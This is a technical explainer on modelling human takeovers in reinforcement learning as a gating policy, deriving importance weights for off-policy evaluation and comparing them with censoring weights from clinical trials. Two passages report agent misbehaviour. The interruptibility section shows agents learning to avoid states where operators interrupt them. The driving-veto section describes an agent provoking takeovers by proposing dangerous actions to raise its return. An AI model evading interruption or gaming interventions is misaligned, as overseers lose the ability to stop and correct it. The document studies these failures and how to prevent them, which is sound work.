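# Modelling the Human Takeover Rule as a Gating Policy in Off-Policy Learning

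## Human takeovers and off-policy learning: the setting

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to choose actions by trial and error, using a numerical reward. Some agents, especially robots, learn while a person, the overseer, watches and can take control when something goes wrong. During a takeover, the overseer chooses the actions instead of the agent. The training data mixes these two ways of acting, and the overseer's choice of when to step in determines which one appears at each moment. Off-policy learning methods use data from one way of acting to evaluate or improve another. To apply them to data with takeovers, one writes the overseer's choice to step in as a probability, called the takeover rule or gate.

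A robot arm makes the situation concrete. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, trained arms on jobs such as pressing a memory card into its slot on a computer motherboard. An operator sits at a SpaceMouse, a 3D mouse, and can seize the arm at any step. For up to a fixed number of steps the operator's action then goes to the robot in place of the agent's, and this can happen several times in one attempt. An image classifier supplies the reward: 1 when the card is in the slot, 0 at every other step. The log of one attempt might look like this (the steps are invented, though the mishap, a card that tilts in the gripper under too much force, is one that Luo and colleagues describe):

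| Step | State | Executed action | In control | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | card above slot, slightly left | move right | agent | 0 |
| 1 | card touching edge of slot | push down | agent | 0 |
| 2 | card tilted in gripper | push down | agent | 0 |
| 3 | card tilted, no progress | lift | human | 0 |
| 4 | card above slot, slightly left | move right | human | 0 |
| 5 | card over slot | push down | agent | 1 |

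The attempt succeeded, but the agent might well have kept pushing a tilted card if left alone. Human steps can make up a large part of such logs. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) had eight people supervise a simulated robot on three tasks and collected about 200,000 steps, about 40,000 of them under human control.

### Policies, values and the importance weight

The state s is the situation at a given step, here the camera images and the position of the arm, and the action a is the command that the robot carries out. A policy π assigns to each action in each state a probability, π(a|s). The return of an episode (one attempt from start to finish) is the sum of its rewards, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

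R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In the log above, the only reward comes at step 5, so the return is 0.9⁵, about 0.59, with γ = 0.9, and 1 with γ = 1. The value of a policy is the expected return when that policy chooses every action. With γ = 1 and a reward only for success, value is the probability of success.

If the agent had acted alone throughout, its average return over many episodes would estimate its value. This is on-policy estimation, because the policy being evaluated produced the data. Off-policy estimation distinguishes the target policy, which is being evaluated, from the behaviour policy, μ, which produced the log.

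In one example decision, the card has just tilted, and the options are to push on, which leads to success 30% of the time, or to lift and realign, which leads to success 90% of the time. The agent pushes with probability 0.8 and lifts with probability 0.2, so its value is 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.42. The log holds 100 episodes, in which the behaviour policy pushed 60 times and lifted 40 times. At the stated rates, 18 of the pushes and 36 of the lifts succeeded, for a plain average of 0.54. This overestimates the agent's value because the log contains twice as many lifts as the agent would have chosen.

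The importance weight corrects the proportions. It is the ratio of the action's probability under the target policy to its probability under the behaviour policy:

w = π(a|s) / μ(a|s)

A push gets the weight 0.8/0.6 = 4/3 and a lift gets 0.2/0.4 = 1/2. The weighted average is (18 × 4/3 + 36 × 1/2)/100 = (24 + 18)/100 = 0.42, the agent's true value. The correction works because each action appears in the log with frequency μ(a|s), and multiplying by w replaces that frequency with π(a|s). It fails if μ never takes an action that the target policy sometimes takes, because the log then contains no outcomes for that action to reweight.

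The weight requires a value for μ. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains that when the behaviour policy is unknown, one can estimate it from the data. Takeover logs are unusual because part of the behaviour policy is a computer program with known probabilities and the rest is a person whose probabilities are unknown.

### The behaviour policy as a mixture

Let the gate variable G be 1 when the human controls a step and 0 when the agent does, and let g(s) be the probability that G is 1 in state s. Write π_A for the agent policy and π_H for the human policy, the probability of each action when the overseer is in control. Then

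μ(a|s) = (1 − g(s)) π_A(a|s) + g(s) π_H(a|s)

The first product is the probability that the agent has control and chooses a, and the second is the probability that the human has control and chooses a. We add them because either the agent or the human can choose the same action.

The figures in the example came from such a mixture. The overseer takes over on a quarter of tilted cards (g = 0.25) and always lifts. Pushes then have probability 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6, and lifts have probability 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.4. Of the 40 lifts in the log, 15 are the agent's and 25 are the overseer's.

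Writing the gate as g(s) assumes that the overseer's decision to take over depends only on the current state. Teegavarapu and colleagues use the same mixture but let the gate depend on recent history, because their participants tended to step in after progress had stalled. The human policy need not be good. In their study, the participants' corrections scored lower than both the actions of a well-trained reference policy and human demonstrations.

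Even π_A(a|s) can mislead if the agent has a memory. Conrad, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides*, simulated drones whose learned policy carries a running summary of past observations. After an outside controller had flown the drone for a while and handed it back, the policy collided more often, apparently because its summary now reflected manoeuvres that it had not chosen. (They model the override as a modified-action decision process, in which a separate function turns the agent's chosen action into the executed one.)

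The mixture also shifts during training. π_A changes as the agent learns, and g changes because operators step in less as the agent improves. A training buffer that spans weeks of work therefore holds data from many behaviour policies. It also combines the agent's own steps with corrective actions that may lie far from anything the agent would do. *Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* (2026) starts from this difficulty.

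### Interruptible agents

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong used the same formula for a different purpose in a theoretical paper, *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They asked how an operator could repeatedly stop a learning agent without teaching it to avoid the stops. In their example, a warehouse robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or carry boxes in from outside for a reward of 1. Carrying is more important, but it rains half the time, and when it rains the operator shuts the robot down and brings it inside, with a reward of 0. The average reward for carrying is then roughly 0.5, ignoring the unrewarded step of going outside. The robot therefore learns to stay inside, although nobody wanted the rain to change its task.

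Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own policy instead of a feature of the world. An interruption scheme has three parts, (I, θ, π^INT). The initiation function I gives the probability, between 0 and 1, that the situation calls for an interruption; it might respond to a signal from a remote control or to a sensor that detects a cliff edge. The number θ_t caps the chance that an interruption follows at time t. The interruption policy π^INT supplies the actions meanwhile, such as backing away from the cliff. The operator INT^θ turns any policy π into an interruptible one:

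INT^θ(π)(a|s) = θ_t I(s) π^INT(a|s) + (1 − θ_t I(s)) π(a|s)

This is the mixture above with g = θ_t I, π_H = π^INT and π_A = π. Orseau and Armstrong also state it for policies that depend on the whole history.

What the change of viewpoint buys depends on the learning algorithm. Q-learning and Sarsa both keep a table Q(s,a) of estimated returns, and both move the entry for the latest state and action towards a target. Where s′ is the next state, the targets are

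Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′,a′), the maximum over all actions a′

Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′,a′), with a′ the action that actually came next

The Q-learning target does not depend on who was in control. Given the state and the action, the reward and the next state are the same whether the agent or the operator chose the action, and the maximum is taken only over values in the table. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) calls such a learning rule neutral. Sarsa, by contrast, takes a′ from the interruptible policy, so every interruption affects the estimate. On average, its target weights the value of the interrupting action by θI and the value of the agent's own choice by 1 − θI.

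Orseau and Armstrong show the consequence in a task with two states and γ = 0.5. In state 1, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a gives 1 and leads to state 2. In state 2, a gives 1 again, but an interruption forces b, which gives 0. Without interruptions, always choosing a has value 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2. With θ at 0.5 or more, that value falls below 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25/(1 − 0.5) = 1.75. Always choosing b has value 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8, so an agent that maximises its return with interruptions included picks b and never enters state 2 or is interrupted again. Its value stays 0.2 below the uninterrupted optimum. Sarsa converges to this behaviour, whereas Q-learning converges to a, as does a variant of Sarsa that draws a′ from the agent's uninterrupted policy when it updates the table.

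The result for Q-learning holds only in the limit. The agent must visit every state–action pair infinitely often, and its own policy must become greedy, always taking the action with the highest estimate. The cap θ must tend to 1, so that the button eventually works reliably, but it must stay below 1 on the way, because if θI were exactly 1 in some state, the agent would never again try its own actions there.

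θ must also approach 1 slowly. For an agent that picks a random action with probability ε, one schedule that works is ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n at the n-th visit to a state, where c and c′ are positive constants no greater than 1. With c = c′ = 1 and two actions, the hundredth visit has ε = 0.1 and θ = 0.9, so each action has at least a 0.1 × 0.1/2 = 0.005 chance of being taken, even if the operator tries to interrupt every time. This minimum chance shrinks like 1/n, and because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, every action keeps recurring. If 1 − θ shrank like 1/n, the minimum would fall like 1/n^1.5, its sum over visits would be finite, and the argument would no longer hold. El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that such slow schedules guard against the worst case, an operator who interrupts constantly, and that faster ones may be enough in practice.

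Human overseers follow no such schedule. An operator who always grabs the arm when the card tilts has g = 1 in that state, so the log never contains the agent's push there. The cap on θ guarantees that the agent's actions can appear in the log, which importance weighting otherwise has to assume.

Orseau and Armstrong remark that I and θ describe the probability that the agent follows the interruption policy once someone has pressed the button. They leave the probability that a human presses it outside the scheme, so θI is not a model of the operator. In the version that El Mhamdi and colleagues give, I is 1 when the button is down and 0 when it is up. If the operator presses with probability 0.25 in some state and θ is 0.9, the human policy controls the step with probability 0.225. The designer chooses θ, but the press probability depends on the operator, and g equals the press probability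 on a robot arm that always yields to its operator. Q-learning does not need the press probability, but an importance weight with μ in its denominator does, and the purpose of modelling the takeover rule is to estimate it.

### Three quantities one may want

In the example, the agent acting alone has a value of 0.42. Robotics papers often measure this value directly. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for instance, runs the final policies of a robot arm without human intervention. Off-policy estimates matter where such runs would be dangerous or expensive, which is often why there was an overseer.

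The value of agent and overseer together is the plain average, 0.54, which needs no weights as long as neither of them changes. It measures how often the job gets done with this person watching, but it is little help in judging the agent unless one also knows how much the person did. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) reports the fraction of steps under operator control separately from the success rate of the converged policy. In the log at the start of this section, that fraction is two steps out of six. The joint value is a poor training objective for the agent, because the agent in the two-state task maximises it by settling for b.

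The remaining aim is to learn a better policy than any that produced the log. *DOLCE* (2025) uses the term off-policy learning only for this, and off-policy evaluation for estimating the value of a given policy. One candidate is to copy the human, but this is doubtful in general. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that in the states where people had intervened, the robot's final policy preferred actions worth at least as much as the human's. In the tilted-card example, the human is right to lift. A policy that always lifts gives each lift the weight 1/0.4 = 2.5 and each push the weight 0, so its estimated value is 36 × 2.5/100 = 0.9. The estimate uses 40 episodes, 25 of which contain a lift only because a person took over.

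## The forms a takeover rule can take

The gate g(s) depends only on the current state, so it leaves out much of how real overseers behave. They react to the action the agent is about to take, keep control for a while once they have it, and remember whether the last few seconds went well. Each of these habits changes how often an action is logged, and therefore its importance weight. In each case, the probability of logging action a is the probability that the agent executes it plus the probability that the human does.

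### A gate on the state alone

Under the simplest rule, the overseer decides without regard to what the agent would do, and the two terms of the mixture μ(a|s) are the probabilities that each controller executes a:

P(G = 0, a | s) = (1 − g(s)) π_A(a|s)

P(G = 1, a | s) = g(s) π_H(a|s)

Dividing the first line by 1 − g(s), the probability that the agent has control, leaves π_A(a|s). So among the steps that the agent executes in a given state, its actions occur as often as its policy prescribes. In the tilted-card log, the agent controlled 75 of the 100 episodes and pushed in 60 of those 75, or 80%, equal to its probability of pushing.

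To evaluate the agent from its own steps alone, one weights each step by the agent's probability of the action, divided by the probability that the action enters the log as the agent's:

π_A(a|s) / [(1 − g(s)) π_A(a|s)] = 1/(1 − g(s))

For the tilted card this is 1/0.75 = 4/3 for pushes and lifts alike.

Straitouri, Singla and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Algorithmic Triage*, use this form in a setting where a program decides whether a machine or a human acts. Their triage policy τ(s) is the probability that the machine acts, so g(s) = 1 − τ(s). During training, the program usually picks the controller with the lower estimated cost but picks the other with probability ε/2. With ε = 0.1, the designers know whether g is 0.05 or 0.95 in each state, which they would not know if a person decided when to take over.

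### A veto on the proposed action

An overseer who sees the agent's proposed action can let it through or replace it. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, set this up in a driving simulator, where a person watches the learning car and can take over the steering wheel or the pedals. Let v(s,a) be the probability that the overseer vetoes action a in state s. The agent proposes a with probability π_A(a|s), and the overseer lets it pass with probability 1 − v(s,a), so

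P(G = 0, a | s) = π_A(a|s) (1 − v(s,a))

A takeover can follow any proposal, so its total probability is a sum over all actions a′:

g(s) = Σ π_A(a′|s) v(s,a′)

After a veto the human draws an action from π_H. The human therefore executes a with probability g(s) π_H(a|s), and the logged action distribution is

μ(a|s) = π_A(a|s) (1 − v(s,a)) + g(s) π_H(a|s)

Li and colleagues give this formula for a v that is always 0 or 1. They use an integral instead of a sum because steering and acceleration are continuous. A year earlier, *Safe Driving via Expert Guided Policy Optimization* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2021) used a version of the formula with a program as the overseer. In that version, an expert driving policy replaces any action to which it assigns a probability below a threshold.

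The weight on an agent-executed step is now 1/(1 − v(s,a)), and it differs from action to action. Suppose the agent proposes a risky action 20% of the time in some state, and the overseer vetoes 90% of risky proposals and 5% of safe ones:

| | Risky | Safe |
|---|---|---|
| Agent proposes | 20% | 80% |
| Overseer vetoes, of those proposals | 90% | 5% |
| Agent executes, of all steps | 2% | 76% |
| Share of agent-executed steps | 2.6% | 97.4% |
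| Correct weight, 1/(1 − v) | 10 | 1.05 |
| Weight from a state gate, 1/(1 − g) | 1.28 | 1.28 |

If an agent proposes a risky action 20% of the time and a safe one otherwise, and the overseer takes over on 90% of risky proposals and 5% of safe ones, the overall takeover probability is g = 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22. The agent executes the other 78% of steps, made up of 2% risky actions and 76% safe ones. Weighting each executed action by the inverse of its probability of being allowed restores the original proportions, since 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 and 0.76 × 1.05 is about 0.8. A state gate, which ignores the proposed action, weights every executed step by 1/0.78 = 1.28, even when its overall takeover probability is correct. Risky actions then make up only 2.6% of the weighted data, about an eighth of their true share, and this share shrinks further as the overseer catches more risky proposals.

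The takeover frequency also depends on the agent. If training reduces risky proposals from 20% to 5%, g falls to 0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0925, although the overseer applies the same rule. An estimate of g(s) from logs collected before training would therefore be wrong for the trained agent, while v(s,a) would still hold. The modified-action decision process, defined in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), allows for this by letting the distribution of executed actions, P_A(a | π, s), depend on the agent's policy π.

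An agent can also push g up. If it learns from results that the human's driving helped to produce, it may learn that proposing dangerous actions increases its return, because doing so brings in a better driver. To prevent this, Peng and colleagues cap the frequency of interventions, and Li and colleagues penalize the agent at the first step of each one. Both switches always reject some actions, so the log contains no examples of the agent executing them.

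The overseer may also compare the proposal with what he or she would have done. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, write the switch as I(s, a_r, a_h), which is 1 if the human steps in and 0 otherwise, where a_r is the robot's proposal and a_h the human's action. For a given proposal, their behaviour policy is

μ(a|s) = (1 − I(s, a_r, a_h)) δ(a − a_r) + I(s, a_r, a_h) π_H(a|s)

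where δ(a − a_r) puts all the probability on the proposed action. The second term has to contain the human policy. Their training algorithm draws the corrective action from it, and the behaviour policy in that place would define μ in terms of itself.

The formula holds for one proposal at a time. Averaging over both the proposals and the human's intended actions gives

P(G = 0, a | s) = π_A(a|s) Σ π_H(a_h|s) (1 − I(s, a, a_h)), summed over a_h

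P(G = 1, a | s) = π_H(a|s) Σ π_A(a_r|s) I(s, a_r, a), summed over a_r

The first line is the veto formula again, with v(s,a) equal to the probability that the human's intended action would trigger the switch. In the second line, the human's logged actions no longer follow π_H, because an action is more likely to appear in the log if it conflicts with what the agent tends to propose.

The tilted card shows the size of the effect. Let the agent push with probability 0.8, as before, and let the operator now be less consistent, intending to lift 90% of the time and to push 10%. The operator steps in exactly when the two disagree. The human then lifts on 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% of steps and pushes on 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%. Pushes are 2.7% of the human's logged steps, although the operator would choose to push 10% of the time. Someone who estimated π_H from the human's steps would find a more single-minded operator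 than the real one. (In this extreme case the whole log, agent and human steps together, follows π_H exactly, since the executed action is always the one the operator intended.)

All of this assumes that the overseer judges an action before the robot carries it out, but people react more slowly. Li and colleagues found a lag between a faulty action and the intervention, so the blame could fall on a later action that was already correcting the fault. In their experiments, a flat penalty for each intervention worked worse than one that grew with the difference between the agent's action and the human's. Because of the lag, the gate's takeover probability at one step depends on an action several steps earlier. Estimating v(s,a) from the action proposed at the moment of takeover would then attribute the veto to the wrong action.

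### Control that persists

An operator who grabs a robot arm usually keeps it for more than one step. Let p(s) be the probability that the overseer takes over at a step when the agent controlled the previous one, and q(s) the probability that the overseer hands back when the human controlled the previous one. Writing m for the previous controller (0 for the agent, 1 for the human), the gate becomes

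g(s, 0) = p(s) and g(s, 1) = 1 − q(s)

and the logged action distribution is

μ(a|s, m) = (1 − g(s, m)) π_A(a|s) + g(s, m) π_H(a|s)

If the takeover probability p is 0.05 and the hand-back probability q is 0.2 in every state, takeovers and hand-backs balance in the long run, so the human's share of control, f, satisfies 0.05 × (1 − f) = 0.2 × f. This gives f = 0.05/0.25 = 0.2, or 20% of steps.

A gate that ignored the previous controller would therefore use g = 0.2 at every step, which gives the right average but the wrong probability for almost every sequence of steps. If the agent has control now, the probability that it keeps control for ten further steps is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.60, but the step-independent gate gives 0.8¹⁰ = 0.11. An importance weight for those ten steps has that probability in its denominator, so it comes out at about 9.3 instead of 1.7. The run lengths are also wrong. With p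 = 0.05 and q = 0.2, the agent runs for 20 steps on average between takeovers and the human keeps control for 5. A gate of 0.2 at every step would produce average runs of 5 steps for the agent and 1.25 for the human.

Adding the previous controller, m, to the state fixes the problem. The gate then depends only on the enlarged state (s, m), so everything derived for a state gate applies. In the example, m is 0 at every step, so each of the ten factors is now 0.95 and their product is 0.60. The weight is 1/0.95 when the agent keeps control and 1/0.2 = 5 when it has just regained control.

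Balazadeh Meresht, De and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Switch Between Machines and Humans*, enlarge the state in this way for a program that chooses who acts. They need the previous controller because each switch carries a cost, standing for the extra mental load on the human. Their switching rule is deterministic. With a probabilistic gate, the enlarged state moves according to

P(s′, m′ | s, m) = P(m′ | s, m) Σ π_m′(a|s) P(s′|s, a), summed over actions a

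where m′ is the controller of the current step, and π_m′ is π_A or π_H accordingly. Nothing on the right-hand side refers to anything earlier than s and m, so the pair is a proper state. The value of the agent acting alone does not depend on m, unless the agent has a memory that the takeover has disturbed. For such agents, the policy itself may need the mode as an input. When Conrad and colleagues gave their simulated drones a flag marking replaced actions, together with the action the drone had itself proposed, the best of three network designs had 74% fewer collisions after hand-back than the standard policy.

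Switching costs alone are enough to make keeping the current controller the best policy. In *Flip-Team*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) treat the human and the automation as a team with one shared cost, and the current controller as a state variable with its own transition rule. Suppose that a switch costs the human 1 and the automation 2, and that an override attempt succeeds half the time. The human should then override once the automation's expected future cost exceeds the human's by 2, because a half chance of saving 2 equals the cost of the attempt. A human in control should hand back only once the human's expected future cost exceeds the automation's by 3, the sum of both switching costs. Between these two thresholds, whoever has control should keep it.

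The override probability in this model is the probability that a takeover happens, which can be lower than the probability that the operator attempts one. If an operator tries to take over on 10% of steps and half the attempts fail because of delays or the interface design, the logged takeover rate is p = 0.05, and the weights should use that value.

Engineers build such gaps in deliberately. The robot in *LazyDAgger* (2021) requests a supervisor when it predicts that its action would differ too much from the supervisor's, and takes control back only when the measured difference falls below a second threshold. In simulation, control switched far less often than with the baseline methods. Cai and colleagues likewise use one function to request help and another, which compares the robot's and the human's current actions, to decide whether help continues. A single gate can therefore include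 both persistence and the veto, with m in the state and v also depending on m.

Sometimes a takeover rule depends on more than the previous controller. In *TakeAD* (2025), a rule-based program stands in for the human driver, and every takeover lasts exactly two seconds. At ten steps a second, the hand-back probability would be 0 for the first nineteen chances and then 1. A constant probability of 1/20 would match the average length, but 62% of its takeovers would be too short. The state therefore has to include the number of steps since the takeover began. Conrad and colleagues write the hand-back probability as a function of this count. They also let the controller variable m take more than two values, because a remote pilot, an onboard collision-avoidance system or a ground system may each seize control and fly differently.

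The human policy can depend on the mode too. Straitouri and colleagues simulate this in their Scenario III, which uses a three-lane road. Their artificial human always overlooks grass, and at the moment of a switch it also overlooks cars, as an inattentive driver might. Suppose this driver is in the middle lane and the next row has one car and two clear cells. On the first step after taking over, the driver picks the lane with the car a third of the time, and on later steps never does. If human stretches last five steps on average and such rows are equally common throughout, the pooled human policy hits the car on 1/3 × 1/5, about 7%, of these rows. That rate is too low for the first step and too high for the later ones. Replacing π_H(a|s) with π_H(a|s, m) in the formula for μ corrects this.

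In Scenario III, a machine policy that kept learning during joint operation with this human outperformed one that the researchers had frozen beforehand. The two performed about equally well in the scenarios without the lapse. The lapse was an assumption of the simulation, so the result shows how such lapses would affect a learning system but not how often real drivers have them. Balazadeh Meresht and colleagues assume for simplicity that switching doesn't change anyone's policy.

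### Recent history

In the history-based mixture of Teegavarapu and colleagues, the recent stretch of states and actions, h, can affect the human's actions as well as the gate:

μ(a|s, h) = (1 − g(h)) π_A(a|s) + g(h) π_H(a|h)

Their proposed gate looks at progress. They take V\*(s), the value of a state under a well-trained reference policy, and compare the present value with the value k steps ago:

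g(h) = α if V\*(s_t) − V\*(s_t−k) < δ, and β otherwise

Here δ is the least progress that satisfies the overseer, and α and β are the takeover probabilities with and without a stall. Let α = 0.3, β = 0.02 and δ = 0.05 (invented figures), and suppose the card is touching the edge of the slot, a state with value 0.5. If the value was also 0.5 five steps ago, the overseer takes over with probability 0.3. If the value was 0.3 five steps ago, the takeover probability is 0.02, so the probability for the same state depends on the earlier value.

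If half the arrivals in this state come after a stall, the average gate is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.16, and fitting a state gate to the log would give that value. Whether it is good enough depends on what it is used to compute.

For a single step it is, provided that the state is fully observed. Let μ̄(a|s) be the average of μ(a|s, h) over the histories that lead to s, and let f be anything that happens at this step, such as the reward or the value of the next state. Full observation means that the expected value of f depends on s and a alone, so call it F(s,a). With the weight w(s,a) = π_A(a|s)/μ̄(a|s), the weighted average of f in state s is

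Σ P(h|s) Σ μ(a|s, h) w(s,a) F(s,a) = Σ μ̄(a|s) w(s,a) F(s,a) = Σ π_A(a|s) F(s,a)

where the sums run over histories h and actions a. The history disappears at the first equals sign, because neither w nor F depends on it. The result is what the agent would get on average by acting in s.

The example shows why full observation matters. Half of all arrivals follow a stall. The agent keeps control in 70% of these and in 98% of the others, so agent steps after a stall make up 0.35 of all arrivals, and agent steps without one make up 0.49. The weight 1/0.84 scales these shares to 0.42 and 0.58, when both should be 0.5. This is harmless if a push has the same prospects after a stall as without one. If the card stalled because of a bent pin that the cameras cannot see, the prospects differ, and the average gate gives too little weight to the bad cases.

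Multiplying average gate probabilities over a trajectory can give the wrong result even when the cameras capture everything. The probability that the agent controls steps 1 to n is the average, over histories, of the product of the factors 1 − g(h), which generally differs from the product of their averages. Suppose that half of attempts are stalled and half are making progress, that each stays that way for ten steps, and that the agent keeps control at each step with probability 0.7 in a stalled attempt and 0.98 in one making progress. The agent then keeps control throughout with probability 0.5 × 0.7¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.98¹⁰ = 0.42, whereas the product of the averages is 0.84¹⁰ = 0.17. The persistence example has the same cause, with the previous controller as the relevant part of the history.

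Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, prove a general version of this contrast. A policy is Markovian if its action probabilities depend only on the current state. A policy's occupancy is the expected number of times, discounted by γ, that it takes each action in each state. Under a mild technical condition that always holds when γ < 1, any policy, even one that uses history, has the same occupancy as some Markovian policy, and therefore the same expected return. In each state, the Markovian policy takes each action with the same frequency as the original policy does on average.

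The illustration has one state and two actions, one that stays and one that ends the episode. A policy that stays three times and then stops needs memory to count its decisions. With γ = 1, its Markovian counterpart stays with probability 3/4 and stops with probability 1/4. Both average four decisions per episode, but the original always makes exactly four, while the counterpart does so with probability (3/4)³ × 1/4 = 0.105. An importance weight with the counterpart's trajectory probability in its denominator would therefore be about 9.5 times too large for the four-decision episode, which the original policy always produces.

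The theorem also applies to training buffers. Even if each episode came from a different version of the agent, or from an overseer whose habits had shifted, a single Markovian policy reproduces the occupancy of the whole buffer. A one-step method can therefore treat weeks of mixed data as the product of one average gate and one average pair of controllers. The theorem does not justify this for methods that learn from whole trajectories. Laroche and colleagues give the example of Decision Transformers, models that learn which actions accompany high returns.

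Anyone who needs the products can add the history to the state, as with the control mode. The last k values of V\* would be enough for the progress gate, and modelling an overseer with a reaction lag requires the last few proposed actions. Estimating the gate then takes more data. Splitting the edge-of-slot state into stalled and progressing arrivals leaves two probabilities to estimate from the same steps, and a gate on ten steps of raw camera images would rarely receive the same input twice.

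## Where the takeover probability enters a value estimate

A log full of takeovers can give an unbiased estimate (one that is right on average) of the value of the agent acting alone if the analyst knows the takeover probability in every state and the gate is ignorable. The state must include whatever the gate depends on, such as the previous controller. The gate is ignorable if, given the logged state, the decision to take over gives no further information about what would have happened under either controller. The takeover probability enters the estimate as one factor per step.

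### The flag weight

Take an episode in which the agent controlled every step. With the overseer present, its probability is

p(s₀) Π (1 − g(s_t)) π_A(a_t|s_t) P(r_t, s_t+1|s_t, a_t)

where p(s₀) is the probability of the starting state, P is the probability of the reward and the next state, and Π multiplies over the steps. If the agent acted alone, the same episode would have the probability

p(s₀) Π π_A(a_t|s_t) P(r_t, s_t+1|s_t, a_t)

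Dividing the agent-alone probability by the logged one leaves the product of the single-step weights, 1/(1 − g(s_t)). An episode with a human-controlled step has probability 0 when the agent acts alone, so its weight is 0. The indicator 1[G = 0], which equals 1 when the agent has control and 0 otherwise, puts both cases into one formula, the flag weight:

W_t = Π 1[G_k = 0] / (1 − g(s_k)), multiplied over steps k = 0 to t

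The environment's probabilities cancel because they do not depend on who is acting. *Conditional Importance Sampling for Off-Policy Learning* (Rowland, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) uses the same cancellation to turn a ratio of trajectory probabilities into a product of action-probability ratios.

With n episodes, the estimate is

V̂ = (1/n) Σ Σ γᵗ r_t W_t

summed over episodes and over steps. Each reward carries only the factors up to its own step, since a takeover at step 8 cannot affect a reward at step 5. Weighting the rewards separately in this way is known as per-decision importance sampling. Rowland and colleagues prove that each term then has at most the variance it would have with the full product. The sum of the terms comes with no such guarantee, because the terms can be correlated. Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019), in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via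 Conditional Importance Sampling*, construct a two-step problem in which the per-decision estimate has a variance of 0.245 and the ordinary one 0.12.

In the memory-card log, the human lifted the card at step 3 and the reward came at step 5, so W₅ is 0 and the success adds nothing to the estimate of the agent's value. The attempt still counts in n, and other attempts in which the agent got through similar states unaided make up for the missing reward.

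A small example shows what goes wrong without the weights. Half of the attempts start with the card well aligned and half with it crooked. The agent succeeds on 90% of aligned attempts and 30% of crooked ones, so its value is 0.6. The overseer decides once, at the start, and takes over on 10% of aligned attempts and 60% of crooked ones. The expected counts for 100 attempts are:

| | Aligned | Crooked |
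|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 50 | 50 |
| Agent keeps control | 45 | 20 |
| Successes among these | 40.5 | 6 |
| Flag weight, 1/(1 − g) | 1.11 | 2.5 |
| Weighted successes | 45 | 15 |

Deleting the attempts with a takeover leaves 46.5 successes in 65 attempts, a success rate of 0.72. The weighted count gives 60 successes in 100 attempts, or 0.60, which is the true value. Deletion overestimates the success rate because the overseer tends to take over on the attempts where the agent does worst.

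### The same weight in clinical trials

Biostatisticians have used this weight for decades, in a method called inverse probability of censoring weighting. They call a patient's record censored when it ends before the outcome is known, for instance because the patient left the study. A patient who changes treatment can also be treated as censored if the question is how patients would have fared on the original one. Robins and Finkelstein (2000), in *Correcting for Noncompliance and Dependent Censoring in an AIDS Clinical Trial*, censored patients when they first stopped or switched therapy, and gave more weight to similar patients who had not. Each patient corresponds to an episode, the assigned drug to the agent, the switch to a takeover, and the probability of not switching in a given month to 1 − g.

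Weights can change an estimate considerably. *Addressing treatment switching in the ALTA-1L trial with g-methods* (Al Tawil, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) reanalyses a lung cancer trial that compared the newer drug brigatinib with crizotinib. Patients assigned to crizotinib could switch to brigatinib only after their disease had progressed, and 65 of the 138 did. Censoring these 65 without weighting the others gave a hazard ratio (the death rate on brigatinib relative to crizotinib) of 1.03, which suggests no benefit. With weights, the ratio was 0.71. Censoring alone removed sicker patients from the crizotinib group and so made that drug look better, much as deleting takeovers makes the agent look better. Both estimates are imprecise, with 95% intervals of 0.64 to 1.73 and 0.42 to 1.21.

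Hernán, Brumback and Robins (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models to Estimate the Causal Effect of Zidovudine*, write the censoring weight as a product over months. The denominator of each factor is the probability that a man in their HIV study remained uncensored that month, given his treatment and health so far. The numerator is the same probability without conditioning on the changing health measurements, which keeps the weights closer to 1. Leaving the numerators out of their treatment and censoring weights hardly changed the estimated effect of the drug but widened its confidence interval by 30%. For takeovers, the numerator would be the average probability that the agent keeps control at that step. It matters only in analyses that pool steps, as theirs did, because it cancels if one averages the rewards at each step and divides by the sum of the weights.

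The textbook *Causal Inference* (2024) has a section entitled "Censoring is a time-varying treatment". On this view, the analyst asks what would have happened if an intervention had prevented all censoring. *On treating right-censoring events like treatments* (2025) warns that this framing, though useful for some arguments, can be misunderstood. The intervention is easier to define for a robot than for a patient who moves away or dies of another cause, because one can disconnect the operator's controls.

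The parallel also suggests a way to use data from after a takeover. Once the human has controlled a step, W_t stays at 0 for the rest of the episode, even if the agent regains control and does well. Keogh, Gran and colleagues (2023), in *Causal inference in survival analysis using longitudinal observational data*, faced a similar loss of data in a registry of people with cystic fibrosis. They start a new artificial trial at each annual visit, include all patients eligible at that visit, and censor patients when their treatment changes from what it was at the start of that trial. For a takeover log, one would start a new record at each agent-controlled step and reset the weight to 1. The push at step 5 of the memory-card log would then count as a success for the agent from the state "card over slot".

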